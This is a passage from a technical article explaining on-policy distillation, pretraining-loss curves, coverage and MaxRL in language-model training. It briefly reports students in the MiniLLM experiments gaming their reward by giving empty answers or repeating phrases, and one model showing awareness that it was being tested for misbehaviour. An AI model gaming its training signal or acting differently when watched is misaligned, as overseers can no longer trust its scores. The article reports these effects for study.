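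The closest evidence is weak. When Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models to summarise news, teacherless training made the larger models' summaries slightly more varied at the same quality, but the difference was not always noticeable on one of the two datasets. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's test on three-digit addition, hiding the earlier digits of the answer let a model learn from fewer examples, and writing the answer backwards helped even more.

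The problem may also be less severe in ordinary text. Frydenlund doubts that it carries over to complex tasks, since small changes to the puzzle made it learnable. Human writing contains easy and hard versions of many problems. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) notes that real reasoning data rarely contains examples that require a very long search before the next step.

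Models that reason before answering can avoid the difficulty by writing the path backwards first. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models to do this, and after only 20 training updates the models solved graphs that required 20 steps of lookahead. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) found that reasoning models did far better on graph problems than an older GPT-3 model prompted to think step by step, but also failed once the problems became complex enough.

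Written reasoning is less obviously a solution for creative work. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that it is unclear what reasoning steps developers should teach a model to write a story. Nagarajan and colleagues add that reasoning methods aim to improve one answer at a time, not to produce many different ones, and that there can be too many candidate ideas for a model to write them all out.

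## On-policy distillation: a teacher that corrects the student's own text

Distillation trains one language model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, which is usually larger. In ordinary distillation, the student learns from existing text written by the teacher or by people, so it has the same exposure bias as any model trained with teacher forcing. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token. The idea comes from DAgger, with a stronger language model in place of the expert.

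### How it works

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The student answers a prompt by sampling from its own distribution.
2. The teacher reads the answer in a single pass and computes the probability it would have given each token, with the student's own words as context.
3. The training program compares the two models' probabilities at every position.
4. The program updates the student, lowering the probability of tokens that the teacher rated as less likely than the student did, and raising the probability of those it rated as more likely.

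For an answer y to a prompt x, with Q for the student and T for the teacher, the usual loss is

loss = Σ [log Q(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t−1) − log T(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t−1)]

Averaged over the student's answers, this is the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher, which developers can compute because both are models.

In the earlier example, the meeting is on Tuesday at 12. Suppose the student's probability is split evenly on both the day and the wording, and it writes "Wednesday at midday".

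| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 0.50 | 0.01 | 3.91 |
| at | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| midday | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The penalty for the wrong day is more than 17 times the penalty for "midday", whereas this student's log loss on the reference "Tuesday at noon" would be 0.69 for each. The teacher also scores "at midday" after "Wednesday", a context that the reference does not contain. The method therefore addresses both the equal treatment of errors and exposure bias.

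The penalty still measures disagreement with the teacher, not harm to the reader. A teacher that gives "noon" a much higher probability than "midday" would also penalise "midday" heavily, and a teacher that has learned a myth will train the student to repeat it.

*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a small Qwen3 model that was asked how many ice cubes would be left in a frying pan. The model treated the question as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. A much larger Qwen3 teacher penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the preceding text. Reinforcement learning with a single score per answer would have shown that the answer was wrong, but not where the reasoning went wrong.

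Comparing the teacher and student on one sampled token at each position takes the least compute. Developers can also compare their distributions over several likely tokens or the whole vocabulary. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that using one sampled token worked about as well as using the student's 4, 16 or 64 most probable tokens. Using only the most probable token was clearly worse.

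### Two versions from 2023

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, introduced generalised knowledge distillation, which treats the source of the text and the measure of disagreement as separate choices:

loss = (1 − λ) × (divergence on existing texts) + λ × (divergence on the student's texts)

With λ = 0 this is ordinary distillation, and with λ = 1 the student trains only on its own text. The divergence can be forward KL, reverse KL or something in between.

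The teacher had 3 billion parameters, and the students had between 77 million and 800 million. Averaged over the student sizes, training on the student's own text improved summaries 2.1 times as much as ordinary distillation did, translation 1.7 times as much, and school mathematics 1.9 times as much. In one test of summarising news, the on-policy method with 5% of the articles and no human summaries beat ordinary distillation with all the articles and their summaries.

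The best divergence depended on the task. Reverse KL did much better than forward KL at following general instructions, while forward KL did well in mathematics. Divergences close to reverse KL often gave better but less varied summaries when sampling at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature narrowed the quality gap, much as tuned decoding did in the MixCE experiments.

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, committed to reverse KL. They argued that a small student cannot represent everything a large teacher might write, which is when the direction makes a difference. Their method also holds each token responsible for what follows it. The reward for token t is

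R_t = log [T(y_t) / Q(y_t)] + log [T(y_t+1) / Q(y_t+1)] + … up to the end of the answer

where each probability is conditional on the text before it.

Each term of this reward is negative on average, so a student could improve its total by stopping early, and some students learned to give empty answers. Small students also learned to repeat phrases, which scored well because a teacher gives high probability to one more repetition. Gu and colleagues divided the reward by the length of the remaining text and sampled from a mixture of the two models' distributions, with 20% weight on the teacher. They also calculated each token's immediate reward exactly, by summing over the vocabulary, to reduce random variation.

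On one set of instructions, GPT-4 graded the models' answers and the reference answers. A student with 1.3 billion parameters trained with these fixes earned 60.7% of the reference answers' score. The same student earned 51.0% when fine-tuned on text from its teacher, and the teacher earned 70.3%. The advantage over fine-tuning was smaller for a LLaMA student with 7 billion parameters, which earned 76.4% with the fixes and 73.6% with fine-tuning.

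Thinking Machines later called reverse KL "unhackable", because a low value always means that the student's behaviour has high probability under the teacher. But the repeated phrases in Gu and colleagues' experiments show that high probability can guarantee little about the quality of text that is unlike anything the teacher would generate.

### Score and compute

On-policy distillation became widely known through reasoning models. Thinking Machines reproduces these results from the Qwen3 technical report, in which the Qwen team continued training an 8-billion-parameter model after ordinary distillation. GPQA-Diamond is a test of difficult science questions.

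| Measure | No further training | With reinforcement learning | With on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| GPU hours of further training | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines then ran its own version. It first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 worked answers, reaching 60% on AIME 2024, and then raised the score to 70% with about 150 updates of on-policy distillation. By extrapolation, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed about two million examples to reach 70%. That would take 9 times as much computation as the distillation, or about 30 times if developers also had to generate the examples.

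These savings leave out the computation needed to train the teacher. In another experiment, the company used reinforcement learning to train the same base model on mathematics, then distilled the result back into the original model. The student caught up with its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, which distillation only has to copy. On this account the two methods complement each other, because distillation needs a teacher that has already found the strategy.

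An earlier version of a model can also serve as the teacher. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the company-question score to 41%.

Li and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers report substantial gains from the method. By July 2026, *Pass the Baton* (2026) described it as standard in post-training, the stages after pretraining.

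### What the teacher has to add

A model with a higher score is not necessarily a better teacher. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, with each of two teachers that had similar mathematics scores. The first teacher was the same student after reinforcement learning, and training with it closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher. The second was a 7-billion-parameter model from the student's family. It scored slightly higher than the first, but training with it did not improve the student at all.

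Li and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, using the model that had been through reinforcement learning as the student. Training with the larger model as teacher lowered the student's score to its level before reinforcement learning, even though the teacher scored slightly higher than the student. Using the student's own earlier version, a much weaker teacher, had almost exactly the same effect. They conclude that models trained on the same data in the same way give very similar guidance whatever their size, and that a teacher must have learned something the student has not already been taught.

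The two models also need to reason in similar ways. In successful runs, the overlap between their 16 most probable tokens rose from about 72% to 91%, while in failed runs it hardly changed. Fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers before the on-policy stage raised the initial overlap and improved the final results.

Maximum likelihood is also useful here because the teacher scores only text the student samples, so it can't teach a fact or method the student never writes. Thinking Machines therefore applies on-policy distillation to models that have already had supervised fine-tuning on the subject. The fine-tuning minimizes forward KL, which gives the necessary tokens some probability, and distillation then uses reverse KL to adjust the balance between them.

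### Self-distillation

When no better teacher is available, developers can make one by giving the student extra information. In self-distillation the teacher is the same model, or a recent copy of it, with a hint f added to the prompt:

T(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t−1) = Q(y_t | x, f, y₁, …, y_t−1)

The hint might be a correct solution, or the error message from a program the student just wrote. Training then moves the model's predictions without the hint towards its predictions with the hint.

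The teacher's extra information can also make its feedback misleading. *VISTA* (2026) shows that a teacher with the reference solution sometimes favours a step that makes sense only to someone who has seen that solution. A student that copies the step learns a shortcut it can't justify from the problem alone. In other cases the teacher gives almost no probability to a sensible step because the reference solution proceeds differently.

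*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that a small step towards a better teacher under reverse KL can make the student worse. The numbers below illustrate the argument with three possible answers, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The last two columns each show the student after one small step.

| Answer | Student | Teacher | Reverse KL step | Forward step |
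|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent (1) | 5% | 50% | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Mediocre (0.5) | 80% | 2% | 70.5% | 72.2% |
| Bad (0) | 15% | 48% | 21.5% | 18.3% |
| Average reward | 0.450 | 0.510 | 0.433 | 0.456 |

The reverse KL step depends on the ratio between the two models' probabilities. The student gives the mediocre answer 40 times the teacher's probability, so the step lowers that probability sharply, and much of what is removed goes to the bad answer. The forward KL step moves every probability a tenth of the way to the teacher's, so the average reward must rise if the teacher's average reward is higher than the student's. With enough steps, both methods would match a fixed teacher. In self-distillation, however, the teacher is often a copy of the student that is updated during training, so bad steps can make the teacher worse too.

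Their method, DistIL, goes back to the forward direction but keeps the student's own text as the context:

loss = −Σ_t Σ_v T(v | x, y₁, …, y_t−1) × log Q(v | x, y₁, …, y_t−1)

where v runs over the vocabulary. This is log loss again, with the teacher's distribution replacing the human writer's token. It also works with a teacher that returns only text and no probabilities. The usual case for reverse KL, that a small student cannot fit a large teacher, is weaker here because the two are the same size.

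DistIL also gives early tokens credit or blame for later disagreement with the teacher, as MiniLLM did. The table compares DistIL with SDPO, a form of self-distillation that uses reverse KL, and with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The science scores are the best averages within five hours of training. For the AIME scores, the models trained on 738 problems that Qwen3-4B had failed 512 times each.

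| Method | Science, Qwen3-8B | Science, Olmo3-7B | AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.5 | 28.4 | 50.3 | 66.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.1 | 62.7 | 50.3 | 66.9 |
| SDPO | 73.0 | 68.8 | 49.6 | 68.3 |
| DistIL | 76.1 | 71.9 | 55.3 | 71.1 |

With reinforcement learning, the models learned nothing from the hardest problems because none of their attempts earned a reward. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct solutions lowered the AIME scores to 43.1 and 65.3. DistIL also improved coverage, the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts. Qwen3-4B's coverage on AIME 2025 was 77.6% with DistIL and 74.1% with SDPO.

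The forward direction does not explain all of this. In the mathematics experiments, another self-distillation method used forward KL without counting later tokens, and reached 51.5 and 69.7 on AIME 2025. On materials science, Agrawal and colleagues found that DistIL did worse when they removed the credit for later tokens. Thinking Machines had seen no practical benefit from looking beyond the next token, so whether this helps may depend on the teacher or the task.

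### Reversed exposure bias

A student that learns from its own text is trained on familiar contexts, but the teacher has to judge text it did not write. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call this reversed exposure bias. They found that the teacher consistently gave the student's tokens less probability than the student did, and that the teacher's predictions after student text differed more from its predictions after its own text as the answers grew longer.

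Neither result is strong evidence of bad guidance. On average, a model's samples have at least as high a log probability under that model as under any other, because KL divergence cannot be negative. Two different solutions also have different next words, even if both are sound.

A better test is to let the teacher finish an answer the student has started. Li and colleagues did this with long student answers. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens the advantage was only 2 points. *O$^2$PD* (2026) reports the same pattern for a teacher that solved 85.8% of a set of mathematics problems alone and a student that solved 73.8%. Some decline is unavoidable because a teacher that takes over later has less of the answer left to change.

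This problem harms training. Li and colleagues tried different limits on the length of the student's answers and got the best results at 3,000 and 7,000 tokens. At 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, performance levelled off or fell, and training became unstable. In the run with the longest answers, the student's predictions became erratic first at the end of its answers, then earlier and earlier.

*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes how the teacher's distribution splits into two peaks after the student makes a mistake, one that continues the mistaken argument and one that turns back. If the student has fallen into a repetition loop, the teacher may also assign high probability to more repetition, in which case it no longer corrects the student.

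### Backtracking to the last sound step

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, MOTAB, stops the student when it strays too far. The student writes one reasoning step at a time, and the teacher's score for a step of n tokens is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives them:

V = [T(y₁) × T(y₂) × … × T(y_n)]^(1/n)

If the teacher gives the three tokens in a step probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05, their product is 0.01, so V is about 0.22. The step fails if V is below a threshold. The threshold is 0.3 when the teacher puts all its probability on one continuation, and lower when it spreads the probability over several.

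Because an error often shows only later, MOTAB searches back from the step that failed to find where V dropped most sharply, and the teacher writes a correct continuation from just before that point. The training text is the student's answer with its mistake left in, followed by a word such as "However" and the teacher's correction. Ordinary fine-tuning on these texts gives the student practice in recovering from its own errors, while the teacher only ever continues correct text.

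With Qwen3-32B as the teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, MOTAB averaged 66.6 across a set of mathematics scores. Fine-tuning on the teacher's own answers gave 52.8, and a method that immediately replaces each rejected step gave up to 59.4. With gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, MOTAB's lead over the step-replacement method was smaller, at 77.6 to 75.1. Removing the backtracking lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 34.2% to 30.8%, a difference of 8 answers out of 240.

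The comparison with on-policy distillation was much closer. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, MOTAB scored 33.8% on AIME 2024, 31.7% on AIME 2025 and 79.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. On-policy distillation scored 32.9%, 30.4% and 79.2%. Wang and colleagues point out that their method needs less memory and time, but these results do not show that reversed exposure bias reduced the student's accuracy by much.

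### Problems the student cannot yet solve

On-policy distillation may do more harm when most of the student's answers are wrong. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distilled a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters into one with 1.7 billion, using only problems that the student solved at most three quarters of the time. They tried eight configurations, varying the loss and the part of the model they trained. The student's divergence from the teacher fell throughout training, but its accuracy also fell in all eight.

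The size of the decline is uncertain. The main test had only 30 problems, and the untrained student's score ranged from 40.0% to 46.7% on repeated attempts. Three runs of the same configuration changed the score by 0, −6.7 and −20 points. The training software did not cause the decline, since it raised a smaller student's score on school mathematics from 43.6% to 48.2%.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a teacher given a wrong argument often predicts how that argument would continue, so a student trained to match the teacher learns to follow its own mistakes more closely. Codex also followed the mistakes in buggy examples, and a teacher trained to predict text has no special protection against doing the same.

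Several groups have tried to make the teacher's guidance more reliable. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) first uses reinforcement learning to train the teacher to reach correct solutions from openings the student has written. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher became much less able to bring a wrong answer to a correct conclusion as more of that answer was already written. Its method therefore trains on the whole of a correct answer but only the opening of a wrong one.

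## Published pretraining loss: what likelihood does predict

Most fixes for the failures of maximum likelihood start from a model already trained with it. If that first stage matters, models with lower pretraining loss should end up more capable. Developers of the largest models rarely share their loss figures, but OpenAI and Anthropic both did in late 2026. The figures show that loss predicts a good deal about a model, though reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without a change in pretraining loss.

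### OpenAI's loss curve

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence of a model trained to predict text and add comparatively little of their own. In November, he released the company's log loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each base model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

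*OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki proposed that AI companies use loss, among other measures, to agree on common limits for pacing development.

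The differences look small because they are averages per token. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. Over 100 tokens of code the gap adds up to 23 nats, so the model with the loss of 0.76 gives the real code about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that pretraining loss measures prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it still tracks perceived performance. The link is easier to see afterwards than in advance. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), remarks that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

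### A faster fall in 2026

The evaluation organisation METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times and adds that scores on a general index of ability did not start rising faster by a similar factor.

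The contrast is partly due to how little loss had changed before. Mowshowitz points out that it hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training.

Some of the steep fall may be catching up, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its 2026 models then benefited from two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact.

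By 机器之心's figures, the loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or 0.043 a year, about 2.4 times as fast. The change at Anthropic is smaller, as gw's explanation would predict, but the comparison uses only a handful of models, and the last one is an unreleased model of the kind that METR excluded for OpenAI.

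Measurement problems may also distort the shape of OpenAI's curve. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress after GPT-4. The sample of held-out code is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how the loss was measured, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

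### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) agrees that developers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss does not account for later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's models provide the clearest evidence. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks on one scale. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and 机器之心 report the figures from Kaplan's article.

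| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss fell by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki says that such reasoning does not lower a model's loss.

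Lower loss did go with higher ability when neither model had that training. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Kaplan therefore describes loss as giving a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound.

The Claude models follow both patterns. Their losses are much lower than OpenAI's only because Anthropic uses different text and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

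| Claude model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

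The three Sonnet models gained 10.5 points with almost no change in loss. Among the seven models from 2026, a lower loss went with a higher score, except for the August model. Anthropic presumably improved its reinforcement learning over the same months, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the gain came from better prediction.

Kaplan considers loss a far better guide to a model's ability than the amount of computation used to train it. Better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains, and most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.

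A stronger base model may also respond better to training in good behaviour. Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 their later training at about the same time, then ran automated tests for misbehaviour. Lower scores are better, and they fell as the pretrained models got larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku to 3.10 for Sonnet, 2.79 for Opus and 2.67 for Fable. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable showed the most awareness that it was being tested.

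### Open models at a fixed loss

How much do models improve without any improvement in prediction? In late November, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each base model on text published after all the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a formula that predicts a finished model's ECI score from the loss of its base model and its release date:

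score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The estimate of c was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), so if two models had equally good base models, the one released a year later would score about seven points higher. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of that improvement (35% to 75%) would have happened even if loss had not fallen.

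The release date is a proxy for everything else that changed over time, including better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Ivanov does not know whether the estimate applies to closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Ivanov measured loss separately on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection. The three losses correlated strongly, and which one he used hardly affected his result. This helps answer another objection to OpenAI's curve, that because recent models train on more code, their loss on code could fall without their becoming better predictors in general.

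He also gives an extreme example of how a high loss can mislead. A model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains one, however capable it is otherwise. Log loss penalizes this harmless gap because it doesn't account for which errors matter. It also doesn't measure errors that build up in a model's own output.

### Coverage

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of what pretraining contributes that can explain why loss only partly predicts ability. It starts from Best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a checker keeps the best. Success depends on whether good answers are probable enough to appear among the N. Earlier studies had found that Best-of-N performance also strongly indicates how well a model will do after reinforcement learning.

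Write P(y|x) for the probability of response y to prompt x in the training data and Q(y|x) for its probability under the model. The measure of coverage at N samples is

Cov_N = probability that P(y|x) / Q(y|x) ≥ N

for prompts and responses drawn from the data. It is the share of human responses to which the model gives no more than 1/N of their true probability. Despite the name, a low value is good, because it means that few responses are out of reach.

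Coverage and loss both depend on the log ratio log(P/Q). The average of this ratio is the forward KL divergence, the part of the loss that training can remove. Cov_N measures the upper tail of the log ratio, as the share of responses for which it is at least log N.

An invented example shows how the two can conflict. Suppose 5% of questions are hard and people answer them correctly 10% of the time. Model A gives every human response half its true probability and puts the other half on nonsense. Model B matches people exactly on ordinary questions, but on the hard ones it gives human responses a thousandth of their true probability.

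| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the data | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Cov_N at N = 100 | 0% | 5% |
| Correct answer to a hard question, 1 sample | 5% | 0.01% |
| Correct answer to a hard question, 100 samples | 99% | 1% |

Model B has the lower loss and gives better answers to most questions on the first try. But Model A is far more useful on the hard questions if you have a checker and can make 100 attempts.

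A low KL divergence still guarantees some coverage. Chen and colleagues show that, for any N above e (about 2.72),

Cov_N ≤ KL(P‖Q) / (log N − 1)

To see why, suppose a share c of responses is out of reach. Their log ratios are at least log N, so they add at least c × log N to the average. The model may give the remaining responses more probability than they have in the data, which makes their log ratios negative, but this can lower the average by at most c. The KL divergence is therefore at least c × (log N − 1). For Model B, this means c is at most 9.6%, which is about twice its true value.

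The guarantee becomes useless for long texts, because the KL divergence of a whole response usually grows with its length. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has a divergence of 10 nats. N would then have to be about 10^44 to guarantee that no more than 10% of responses are out of reach.

### Falling loss and worse coverage

Chen and colleagues compared KL divergence and coverage on a graph-reasoning task. KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to problem length, but coverage got no worse, so the bound was much too pessimistic.

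Within a single training run, the KL divergence fell steadily while coverage sometimes got worse. When that happened, a later version of the model could have a lower loss than an earlier one but a smaller chance of producing a correct answer among N samples. Loss and coverage predicted success about equally well when N was small, but coverage predicted it better when N was large. Choosing a saved version of the model with a tournament designed to favour coverage gave better results than choosing the one with the lowest KL divergence.

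Maximum likelihood nevertheless tends to produce good coverage because of the logarithm. Each training example to which a model gives at most 1/N of its true probability lowers the model's log likelihood by at least log N compared with the true distribution. A model that does this on many examples can hardly make up the difference on others, so it will not have the highest likelihood. Chen and colleagues use this argument to derive a bound on Cov_N that, unlike the bound from KL divergence, does not grow directly with the length of the text.

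Their simplest example shows how coverage can be good when the loss is terrible. Suppose one response in 10,000 is of a rare kind and the training set has 1,000 examples. About 90% of the time, the training set contains no rare responses, and the maximum-likelihood model gives them zero probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, even though the model is unable to produce only 0.01% of responses.

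The bound assumes that some available model matches the data exactly and that training finds the model with the highest likelihood. Real training instead takes many small steps. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a simplified family of models, the most basic version of this procedure can make coverage worsen with length. Limiting the size of each step removes the problem, and Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, does something loosely similar.

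Developers cannot measure coverage of human text directly, because nobody knows P, the distribution that text comes from. Matching the training data more closely also will not give a model good answers to a question if the data contain none.

This account fits the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Pretraining gives good answers some probability, and reinforcement learning, whether it rewards correct solutions or human preferences, makes them common. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes samples, so it depends on pretraining's coverage. The base model's loss stays the same no matter how much reinforcement learning raises the success rate.

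Nobody has published coverage for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, so this explanation remains untested for them.

### Applying the logarithm to success

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually maximises the average success rate, which drops the logarithm that protects coverage during pretraining. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it back. The method, MaxRL, treats a correct answer as the observation whose probability training should maximise. If p is the chance that the model solves a given problem, the two objectives are

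standard reinforcement learning: maximise the average of p

maximum likelihood: maximise the average of log p

Raising the success rate on a problem from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 51% under the first objective, but 35 times as much under the second, because log 2 is 0.69 and log(51/50) is 0.02. The slope of log p is 1/p, so each problem's influence on training is inversely proportional to its success rate p.

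A program cannot compute p for a language model, because too many different answers may be correct. It can only sample answers and check them. The researchers get round this by writing the logarithm as a sum:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Here (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. Standard reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, the chance that a single attempt fails. Maximum likelihood includes the terms for every k, which is why it preserves coverage.

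The first N terms are easy to optimise. The program samples N answers and averages the training signal over only the correct ones, dividing by their number instead of by N. If one of 16 answers is correct, it gets full weight instead of a sixteenth, and if eight are correct, each gets an eighth. More samples bring the objective closer to the true logarithm, whereas in standard reinforcement learning they only make the estimate less noisy.

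The table shows the weight of a problem at three success rates. GRPO, a widely used method, divides rewards by their standard deviation across the sampled answers.

| Success rate | Standard | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 terms | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO also favours hard problems, but it gives just as much weight to problems that the model almost always solves.

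One test compared MaxRL with exact maximum likelihood on an image classifier, which made the comparison possible because it computes the probability of the correct label directly. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched ordinary training with log loss. Standard reinforcement learning made no real progress because the untrained classifier was seldom right.

The contrast was similar for a small transformer learning to navigate a million different mazes. Training with MaxRL on four attempts per maze did better than training with a standard method on 128.

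The team also trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. On four tests, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on the first attempt. GRPO lowered the chance of finding a correct answer among many samples, a loss of coverage like that which sharpening can cause. MaxRL raised that chance above both the base model's and GRPO's in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect checker, repeated sampling was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient with MaxRL as with GRPO.

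MaxRL's advantage can take time to appear. One experiment trained a 360-million-parameter model for up to 50 passes through a set of school mathematics problems. The other methods peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL learned more slowly, but it overtook them after about 30 and was still improving at the end.

These results are compatible with the experiments on mathematics solutions, where removing the extra weight that log loss gives to improbable tokens often helped. Those tokens were often just one writer's choice of words, and a model could solve the problem without them. MaxRL applies the logarithm to the probability of any correct answer, so a low value reflects how hard the problem is for the model rather than unusual wording. If the answer key is wrong, however, the same weighting would magnify the error, because a capable model rarely gives the key's answer.

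MaxRL handles only answers that are either right or wrong. It skips any problem on which all the sampled answers fail, so it still needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. The largest model in these tests had 4 billion parameters.
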